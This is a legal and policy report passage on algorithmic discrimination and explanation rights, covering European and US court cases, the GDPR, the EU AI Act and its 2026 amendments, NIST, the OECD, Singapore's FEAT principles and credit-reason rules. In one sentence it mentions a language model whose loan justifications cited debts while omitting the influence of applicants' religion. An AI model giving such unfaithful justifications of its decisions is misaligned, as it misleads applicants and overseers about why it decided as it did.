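The reason an employer gives for a decision must also be one that could have produced it. In Brunnhofer (2001), described in Thompsons' *Brunnhofer v Bank der Osterreichischen Postparkasse AG*, an Austrian bank paid a woman a lower supplement than a male colleague in the same job classification and cited differences in their performance. The European court held that an employer can't justify pay that was unequal from the day of appointment by differences that emerge only once people are doing the job. This is a legal version of the demand for faithful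 explanations, but it rules out only reasons that arose after the decision.

In December 2020, the Tribunal of Bologna ruled on a system that Deliveroo had used to rank couriers, which gave those with better scores earlier access to shifts. The system treated couriers who missed a shift because of a strike the same as those who simply didn't turn up. The tribunal found indirect discrimination, partly because Deliveroo had the burden of proof and had not shown how the algorithm worked in practice. The unions could describe the rule's effect without seeing the code, so they could make their initial case much more easily than a rejected borrower could.

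EU member states had until June 2026 to put a directive on pay into national law. Under it, an employer that breaches certain transparency duties must prove that it didn't discriminate, but no similar rule covers loans.

Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) complain in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* that Germany's planned reform of its equal treatment act does not address algorithmic discrimination. They give the example of a delivery service that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its identity check failed to recognise his face. The driver would know that the check had failed, but probably not how often it failed for white drivers.

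### Three rulings on systems used by the state

Other areas of law can make a public authority answer for missing information before anyone has shown a gap between groups.

The Dutch government's SyRI system linked records from many agencies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups challenged the legislation behind it. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

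The court found that nobody could check whether SyRI discriminated. The state had used the system in what it considered problem neighbourhoods, which created a risk of bias against poorer people and people with a migrant background. Without the model and indicators, the court couldn't tell whether the state had dealt with that risk, or even verify the state's description of the type of model. These gaps in the evidence counted against the government because a state that interferes with private life has to justify the interference.

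In Bridges, decided in August 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff who had been near the cameras twice, brought the case. British public authorities must consider how their policies affect equality, and the court held that the police had breached this duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

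The manufacturer had declined to reveal details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. The court thought this understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not pass their duty on to a supplier. Having an officer check each match before anyone acted on it did not satisfy that duty either.

The police had some figures on the sex and ethnicity of the people the system had matched to a watchlist. But the system almost immediately deleted the data of everyone else who walked past, which protected their privacy but meant that nobody could check for bias by calculating error rates for each group. The judges had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police were still in breach because they had failed to investigate whether it was.

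The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a much more permissive view of secrecy in State v. Loomis (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges linked to a drive-by shooting. At sentencing, the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores among other factors. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, and that using sex as an input was unlawful.

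The court ruled against him because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. In Górski's (2026) reading of the case in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, secrecy was acceptable because the decision had this separate rationale. The court also barred judges from treating a score as the determining factor and required a written warning with every COMPAS report. The warning states, among other things, that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities.

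Checking the COMPAS inputs would have caught a wrong conviction date, but not an unreasonable weight in the model. The warning is also a weak safeguard. In the European Commission's experiment, a warning was not enough to stop professionals from following a model that openly used gender. The best defence of the Loomis ruling is that the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but it is hard to test, perhaps even for the judge.

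These outcomes differed more because of the legal questions than because of how secret the systems were. Loomis had to show that a secret score had made his sentence unfair, whereas in the two European cases the authority had to show that it had limited or investigated the risk.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents pay for childcare and receive an allowance based on their income. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay huge sums over small mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

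Górski, drawing on earlier research, writes that opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to the discrimination, and that the authorities "fully succumbed to algorithmic bias". The first claim is right, but the second overstates the algorithm's role.

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with high scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, reviewers received no explanation for a high score, so they didn't know what problem to look for.

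Officials also discriminated without the model, using nationality when they searched for organised fraud. In one case in 2014, they stopped payments to about 300 families without relying on a risk score, because they suspected the families' childminding agency. Many of these parents had a migrant background.

The ruinous debts came from how officials and judges interpreted the law. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance, not just the part in dispute. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

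A hypothetical example separates the effect of biased selection from that of a strict repayment rule. Suppose 10% of families in each of two groups make a €300 mistake in a €10,000 allowance, and the authority checks 5% of group A and 20% of group B. Out of every 1,000 families in each group, it catches 5 in group A and 20 in group B. If it reclaims the whole allowance, group A loses €50,000 and group B loses €200,000. If it reclaims only the €300, they lose €1,500 and €6,000. Group B loses four times as much as group A under either rule because the authority checks it four times as often, and reclaiming the whole allowance makes both groups' losses about 33 times as large.

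The lack of stated reasons made both problems harder to correct. Parents often didn't know which document was missing or why the authority suspected them, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. On appeal, parents couldn't answer an accusation they couldn't identify. Even those who proved that the mistake was tiny lost, because the courts considered full repayment compulsory. Without successful appeals, the authority was under little pressure to examine how it selected people.

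Better explanations would have helped some parents, but a parent with a completely accurate explanation of her risk score would still have owed the full amount.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask about a decision without alleging discrimination. Under Article 22, an organisation generally may not fully automate a decision that changes someone's legal position or affects them about as seriously. Under the main exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the introductory text.

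Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) said that no legally binding right existed. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) still found no general right, and noted that recitals lack the legal force of the articles. Two rulings by the Court of Justice have made that debate largely obsolete for automated decisions.

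The SCHUFA case (2023) concerned a woman whose bank had refused her a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but kept the weights secret, and it maintained that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a lender can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on someone else's score. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation and the bank wouldn't have had one to give.

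In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, the court set out what an explanation must contain under EU law. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment of her was unfavourable. The court held that she could require the agency to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might suffice, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

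The ruling also changed how companies can use trade secrets. Górski describes earlier national cases in which people asked for source code or scoring formulas. Courts generally held that people didn't need enough information to recalculate their scores, and let companies disclose only details such as the categories of data and the main factors. An Amsterdam appeal court required disclosure of only the overall weights, not the reasons for an individual decision. That approach is difficult to reconcile with the 2025 ruling, which is about how a company used one person's data to reach a specific result.

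A company that claims a trade secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see. National law can't make refusing access the general rule. Secrecy therefore no longer prevents all scrutiny, but the official who receives the model needs the skills to understand it. The official decides only what to disclose, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to check whether the model discriminates.

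A refused applicant from South could use these rights to learn that a North address would have changed the decision. She still wouldn't get the approval rates for groups A and B, because Article 15 covers only her own data. Hundreds of applicants could pool their answers, but most people who ask for explanations were refused, so the pool would be a poor sample.

Górski thinks even a good technical explanation isn't enough for consumers. For consumer credit, he considers a newer EU credit directive more important than the GDPR or the AI Act. It requires a clear explanation whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if the decision isn't solely automated. But the directive's wording is still vague, and he warns of a "regulatory fiction" in which lenders formally comply by supplying weights that borrowers can't use.

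He proposes that lenders instead justify their decisions as judges do. A judge has to give reasons, based on facts and law, that the parties can challenge, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind the decision. Similarly, a lender should set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. It shouldn't be enough for a bank to say that it followed an agency's score, just as a judge can't merely say that an expert gave an opinion.

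This would be a big improvement on a form letter. An applicant can dispute "your income doesn't cover these repayments under our lending rules" more easily than a list of weights. But a justification can be lawful and convincing without being the reason for the decision. The language model that cited applicants' debts but left out the effect of their religion was already producing such justifications. Disparate treatment cases depend on whether the protected characteristic influenced the decision, and an argument written to defend the decision won't reveal that.

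In Górski's example of a useful technical explanation, an applicant learns that the lender would have approved his loan if he had been 50 or younger, which he could use to allege age discrimination. A lender that supplied only a justification would presumably leave out the age limit. Górski wants the right to cover technical explanations too, but he is willing to leave the model's exact workings in a black box. For detecting discrimination, it would be safer to require a justification and an independent test of whether it matches the model's behaviour.

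### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. This is the largest of these cases by money, though it is not a discrimination case. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and the deactivation became permanent if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive.

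The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers as much about those decisions as Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final judgment.

Customer ratings could easily carry customers' prejudices into decisions about drivers. The authority didn't need to investigate that, because a deactivation with no human involvement can break Article 22 even if it treats every group alike. Article 22 is therefore easier to enforce than equality law, but Uber could comply with it by adding a competent human reviewer and a clear notice, even if the ratings remained biased.

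Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* proposes disclosures that would address the problem more directly. Platforms would publish a register of the algorithms that affect workers, with the source and importance of each input. If an input is too obscure to describe, the platform would have to explain how it audits the results for discrimination.

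### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case concerns hiring software, and much of the dispute has been over access to data. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026). Some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs argue that his résumé could have revealed his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

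Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it part of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In May 2025, she provisionally let people with similar age discrimination claims join the case.

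Opacity delayed one plaintiff's claim by a few months but did not keep the plaintiffs out of court. In March 2026, Lin dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how the tools discriminated (HR Dive, 2026). The plaintiffs then alleged that the tools could detect signs of illness, such as medical leave and gaps in employment. This plausible account of a proxy for disability was enough at this stage, and Lin allowed the claim in June (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

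Proof requires data, and the plaintiffs have had trouble getting them. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled on several of their requests, as described by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*:

- Workday can keep its bias-testing data confidential under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.
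- Workday doesn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to demand them from customers. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead.
- Workday has to hand over its own workforce and contractor-compliance reports, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

The ruling on privilege may matter well beyond this case. Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs can't see the results, and the magistrate judge held that mentioning the tests in public did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. Companies might test less if every bad result became evidence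 against them, but privilege also lets them reassure customers with tests that no outsider can check.

Some of the evidence is missing for reasons other than secrecy. In an order available from Justia, the court said there was strong evidence that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any of them.

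The plaintiffs asked for class-action status in September 2026. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those people, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contain no ages. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

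Under the reasoning in Danfoss, Workday's secrecy might have shifted the burden of proof, but only if the plaintiffs first showed a difference between groups. The American rule is narrower. Under the main federal employment statute, plaintiffs with race or sex claims may challenge a hiring process as a whole if they can't separate its parts for analysis. They still have to show that the process affects groups differently, which requires data on applicants.

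Most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not one of Workday's disputed features hurt their chances, which weakens one of the company's arguments. Workday says that applicants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruiting system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 8 for every 100 applications. A feature could halve older applicants' chances, from 8% to 4%, and nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer. Detecting an effect of that size would require data on the applicants' ages and the employers' decisions.

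## How international and European frameworks treat the three risks

The plaintiffs suing Workday lack data that link applicants' ages to employers' decisions. A governance framework could require someone to produce such data before a dispute begins. Few do, partly because many frameworks list bias and opacity as separate problems without considering how one affects the other. For example, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, lists bias and a lack of transparency as risks, together with poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack.

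### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in January 2023 goes further than most in relating the risks to one another. It is voluntary and names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should:

- do its intended job accurately and consistently (validity and reliability)
- not endanger people or property (safety)
- withstand attacks and recover from failures (security and resilience)
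- have someone answerable for it, and information available about it (accountability and transparency)
- let people learn how and why it reached an output (explainability and interpretability)
- protect personal information (privacy)
- keep harmful bias under control (fairness)

NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI shows validity and reliability as the base. Accountability and transparency are in a box beside the others because NIST thinks they relate to every other characteristic. The diagram gives explainability and fairness no special position.

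A single refusal illustrates NIST's distinction between what happened, how and why. The applicant from South would learn through transparency that a model scored her at 0.35 and that the lender required 0.50. She would learn through explainability that her postcode lowered her score by 0.225 and her income raised it by 0.075. Through interpretability, she would learn what the score means in context, for instance that borrowers like her have defaulted more often. All three answers could be correct, and she still wouldn't know that group B's approval rate is 0.70 times group A's.

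NIST states that transparency doesn't guarantee fairness and that opacity makes fairness hard to judge. Evidence from audits fits both statements fairly well, although approval rates can reveal a gap between groups however complex the model is.

NIST also accepts that the characteristics can conflict, for example when making a system more interpretable reduces privacy. It does not rank them, but says organisations should resolve such conflicts openly, according to the values at stake, and justify their decisions. This is sensible, but it leaves the lender free to decide that accuracy matters more than reducing the gap, provided it records its reasons.

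The framework's list of tasks mostly drops the links between the three risks. It has separate tasks for examining risks to transparency, explaining the model, and evaluating fairness and bias. A company could complete all three without checking whether its explanations would reveal the bias it had measured.

NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The fairness characteristic covers harmful bias, so the plan doesn't obviously require NIST to drop it, but it could well lead to weaker wording.

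### The OECD principles

The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, cover non-discrimination under one principle and transparency and explainability under another. Explanations under the second principle are meant to let people challenge outcomes that harm them.

The revision loosened the connection between explaining an outcome and enabling people to challenge it. The 2019 version called for people to be able to challenge an outcome based on plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 version makes explanation and challenge separate commitments. Organisations should explain the data, factors or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", so that people can understand it. They should also provide information that enables people to challenge the output, but this commitment has no such condition and doesn't specify what the information should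 contain.

The split may be an improvement. Some challenges, such as a claim of disparate impact, don't require an explanation of the model. Under the 2024 wording, a lender whose model is too complex to explain would still have to give applicants something, but the principles don't specify what, so the lender could give them just a phone number for complaints.

The OECD's commentary suggests that an explanation might cover why similar-looking circumstances led to different outcomes. Such an explanation addresses discrimination more directly than a list of factors does. If the lender had to explain why it approved someone in North with the same income, it would need to mention postcode. The commentary also warns that requiring explainability may reduce accuracy, privacy or security, and that the cost may fall hardest on small firms.

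### From developer to applicant under the AI Act

The AI Act is binding, although most of its duties won't apply until December 2027. It treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, along with hiring and access to public benefits. If the lender buys its model from a developer (a "provider" in the Act) that trained it on loans from across the country, the two companies have separate but linked duties. A lender that built its own model would have both sets. A scorecard whose points the staff set by hand could produce exactly the same gap, but it would probably fall outside the Act because a recital excludes systems based on rules that only people have defined.

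The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure. That duty would cover the mistake in the US health programme, where the developer used medical costs as a stand-in for medical need.

The lender's gap could remain despite all of this. In the example, people in North repay more often than people in South regardless of group, so a model trained on perfect data would still approve fewer people in South. The data must reflect the geographical setting where the lender will use the model, but only as far as the intended purpose requires. A developer with customers in hundreds of towns is unlikely to study how segregated each one is. The Act also doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use when measures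 conflict, so the developer can pick one on which its model does well.

The developer then gives the lender instructions, which the European Commission's *Article 13* governs. They must state the model's accuracy and any foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. The lender most needs to know about the model's ability to explain its outputs and its performance for particular groups, but the developer has to describe the first only "where applicable" and the second only "when appropriate". A developer that never recorded borrowers' ethnic origin has no results for groups A and B to pass on, and could argue that producing them wasn't appropriate. The developer has to file the instructions in a public EU database, so applicants and outside auditors can read them, but any group results the developer left out will be missing there too.

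Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, sets out the rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. A loan officer who meets these requirements could still see only one application at a time, and nothing in Article 14 requires anyone to show her approval rates by group. In experiments, professionals followed a biased model even after a warning.

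Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. This assessment is the best opportunity to combine the developer's knowledge of the model with the deployer's local knowledge, such as what a lender knows about the town it serves. According to Recital 96, the requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. A private employer that uses AI to screen CVs generally doesn't have to do an assessment, although hiring is also a high-risk use.

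The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the lender to identify the groups its system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, taking the developer's instructions into account. Someone at the lender probably knows that most of group B lives in South. But the lender can complete the assessment without calculating approval rates, and if the instructions contain no results by group, it has little other information about how the system affects each group. It must send the assessment results to a supervisory authority but doesn't have to publish them, whereas a public body has to put a summary in an EU database. The lender may also lack the skills to do the assessment well. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2025), interviewed developers, deployers and experts, and reports that many of those who develop, sell or use high-risk AI don't know how to assess such risks systematically.

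The refused applicant can ask the lender for an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles her to learn what role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision, so she might find out that her postcode counted against her. She can look up the developer's instructions in the public database, but she has no right to see the lender's impact assessment or its approval rates by group, which the lender may not have calculated.

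Authorities can see much more. Supervisors can obtain the developer's documentation and training data. National bodies that enforce equality law can ask supervisors for documents and, if these aren't enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, request a technical test of the system. This may be the most useful part of the Act for detecting disparate impact, but an authority needs a reason to look, and one applicant's explanation may not provide one.

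### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main effect on the lender is delay. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as credit, hiring and public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices
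- 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The Commission had proposed letting the rules start earlier if enough guidance was available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates.

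Article 86 is in a different part of the Act and was not postponed, but it has no practical effect yet. Commission officials explained in slides on the proposal, published in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody yet owes an explanation under Article 86. The final text keeps that arrangement.

Some private systems may remain exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the lender's model is in use by 1 December 2027 and its design stays the same, the lender apparently won't owe explanations under Article 86, since the exemption covers the Act's duties on deployers as well as developers. The exemption may also discourage repairs. Replacing postcode with rent payments would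 reduce the gap in the earlier example, but would bring the whole system under the Act if it counts as a significant change.

Other amendments affect the flow of information:

- The lender can reuse parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. This saves work, though a privacy assessment may contain nothing about approval rates.
- Equality bodies now have to request documents created under the Act through the supervisory authority. They keep any powers they have under other laws to ask a company directly.
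- Developers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff have enough knowledge of AI. They have to take measures to support its development, with no guaranteed level.
- A developer that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules, despite its being used in a listed area, still has to register it. It no longer has to include a summary of its reasons in the public database.

The amendments therefore reduce what outsiders can see in a few places. On data for bias testing, they go the other way.

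### Explanations under the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which covers assessments of whether a borrower can repay, gives someone refused a consumer loan in the EU a more useful right than Article 86 of the AI Act. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, and member states implement it through national law.

| | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
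|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Decisions based on high-risk systems in credit, hiring, benefits and other listed areas | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
| Main exclusions | Cases where other EU law already gives the same right | Mortgages and most loans above €100,000 |
| What the person can learn | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
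| What the person can do next | Complain to a supervisory authority | Give her view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision |
| Practical effect from | 2 December 2027 | 20 November 2026 |

The directive applies whether or not the lender's system counts as AI, so it would cover a scorecard designed by hand and calculated by a computer, which the AI Act probably wouldn't. It also pairs the explanation with a review by a person at the lender, so an applicant who learns that the lender had her income wrong can get the decision reconsidered.

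For consumer loans, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may add very little, because it applies only where no other EU law provides that right. The GDPR narrows it further, since the Court of Justice has already recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions, including scores that a lender relies on heavily. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces a recital that describes the AI Act's right as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, which seems to overlap a good deal with that case law. Article 86 is likely to matter most where a person makes a real decision with substantial help from AI, as many recruiters do.

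BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) places more importance on the right. BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, argues that explanations let people detect discrimination and complain about it. It wants official guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked and would have to justify any refusal. It also suggests that an explanation could reveal that a system used biased data or lacked proper validation.

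That last hope seems too optimistic. The "main elements of the decision" in one person's case don't naturally include how the developer tested the model, and a faithful explanation can name a proxy without showing that it is one. BEUC's proposal for a second step is stronger. It would let an applicant take her explanation to a supervisory authority. She wouldn't have to prove anything about group B, only give the authority, which can obtain the data, a reason to investigate. A hundred complaints that mention South would give it more reason to do so than one would.

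The directive deals with explanation and discrimination in separate articles. Article 6 forbids credit conditions that discriminate by nationality, place of residence or other grounds such as ethnic origin, but allows conditions to differ when objective criteria justify it. The reference to residence was probably meant to protect people living in another member state, so it may not cover different treatment of two postcodes in the same town. Even if it does, the lender would argue that repayment rates are an objective criterion. Article 18 entitles the applicant to an explanation of the logic of her own assessment, but she can't judge from that whether the lender's argument is right.

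### Collecting sensitive data to test for bias

To calculate its ratio of 0.70, the lender has to know which applicants belong to group B. The groups differ in ethnic origin, and the GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and a few other sensitive matters. The rule protects people from misuse of their data, but it can also stop a lender from finding out that it is treating those people worse. Testing for gaps by sex or age is legally easier because the prohibition doesn't cover them.

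A lender can get around the prohibition by asking applicants for explicit consent. It wouldn't need consent from everyone, since about 117 decisions per group are enough to detect a gap of this size. But the applicants who agree may differ from those who refuse, and applicants may reasonably hesitate to tell a lender their ethnic origin.

Guessing people's groups can give badly wrong results. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the lender guesses from names, correctly for 80% of each group, with errors unrelated to its decisions. Its apparent approval rate would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 42% = 56.4% for group A and 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 60% = 45.6% for group B. The ratio would be 0.81, just above the four-fifths benchmark. Guessing from postcode would also be correct for 80% of each group, but the lender would then be comparing North's 66% with South's 36%, and the ratio would be 0.55, well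 below the benchmark. A guess about someone's ethnic origin may also count as sensitive data itself.

The original AI Act made an exception for bias testing, but only for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the developers of other AI systems. The European Union says it included deployers because their actions can also cause bias, which is the lender's situation. Article 4a is already in force, well before the duties it is meant to support take effect.

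The lender may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It has to secure the data, control who sees them, keep them from other parries, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The Commission had proposed loosening one of these conditions from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that the stricter wording stay, and the final text kept it.

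These safeguards make auditing harder. If an independent auditor counts as another party, the lender can't hand over the records that link decisions to ethnic origin. The auditor would have to send the lender tests to run, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam, and trust the results. The lender also can't send individual records to the developer, which may be the only one able to repair the model. After deleting the records, the lender can still track the gap using totals for each group, but searching for a less discriminatory model requires individual records every time someone trains a new candidate.

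The biggest weakness is that Article 4a permits deployers to test for bias but expressly does not require them to. The developer must look for bias but may know nothing about North and South. The lender knows the town and may now collect the data, but a cautious legal department could easily decide that not collecting it is safer, because a lender that has never calculated the 0.70 figure has no record of it.

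The lender also has to keep what it learns about ethnic origin out of its lending decisions, because the Consumer Credit Directive bars the use of sensitive data in assessing a borrower's ability to repay. The lender could use group membership to find the gap, and probably to choose between models, but not to set separate cut-offs for groups A and B.

### Singapore's principles for banks and insurers

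In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published 14 voluntary principles for the use of AI in finance, known as FEAT (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency). They are structured differently from the AI Act.

Under the fairness principles, which start with results, an AI-driven decision should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify it. The firm should also justify any use of personal attributes as inputs, and regularly review its models and data for accuracy and unintentional bias. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the most explicit duty to look for bias applies to the developer's data sets.

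The regulator later worked with banks and technology companies on a method for checking fairness, with credit scoring as one of the first cases. A firm using the method states what the system is for, examines its data and models for bias, measures the disadvantage to each group, justifies the personal attributes it uses, and plans how to monitor the system. The lender would have to calculate its approval gap to measure the disadvantage. If it treated postcode as a personal attribute, it would also have to compare what postcode adds to its predictions with the harm to group B. It would therefore have to decide whether postcode is an acceptable reason for the gap.

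Explanations have a smaller role. Customers can ask what data about them the firm used and how it affected the decision, and they can appeal. The stated purpose of telling customers about AI is to increase public confidence. Nobody expects customers to discover discrimination from their own refusals, which is realistic.

The drawback is that an applicant can't sue a lender for ignoring the principles, and a firm that follows the method doesn't have to publish its results. The lender might conclude that higher repayment in North justifies a ratio of 0.70, and people in South would have no way of knowing.

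## How United States rules treat explanation and discrimination

Borrowers who are refused credit in the United States have an enforceable right to specific reasons, which borrowers in Singapore lack. Since 2025, however, federal regulators and Colorado's legislature have kept duties to explain decisions while removing duties that concern discrimination. Both changes have much the same effect on a refused applicant, who can find out why a system turned her down, but often nobody has to check whether it turns down her group at a higher rate.

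### Reasons for a refusal of credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by characteristics such as race, sex, age and national origin. It also entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. The Senate committee behind the 1976 changes thought lenders who had to explain their refusals would be less inclined to discriminate.

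Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it turns her down, it must either give the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or missed the passing score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, but it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

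A lender with a scorecard can pick the reasons in several ways, and they can give different answers. It might compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. The commentary accepts both. Suppose the points are:

| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 20 |
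| Average of people who just passed | 24 | 25 |

The applicant is furthest behind on income when compared with all applicants, but on savings when compared with people who barely passed. Either would be an accurate reason. With dozens of factors and room for only four in the notice, the choice of comparison could determine whether postcode appears.

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular applying this duty to complex models. The bureau said that lenders couldn't use a model that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model was no defence. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to validate them. In September 2023, it issued another circular about lenders that tick the nearest entry on its sample form. If a model rejected an applicant because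 of her profession, for instance, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, so the lender can't lawfully go back to form letters. But a lender that uses thousands of decision trees could now argue that an unvalidated feature attribution is good enough, and a court would have to decide without current guidance from the bureau.

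### Who can act on the lender's gap

The applicant from South therefore still gets her reasons, and they may well include postcode. It is harder for her to challenge the gap between the approval rates of 60% and 42%, because in April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, with effect from July 21. Disparate treatment is still unlawful, but she can't infer the lender's motives from a notice that names postcode.

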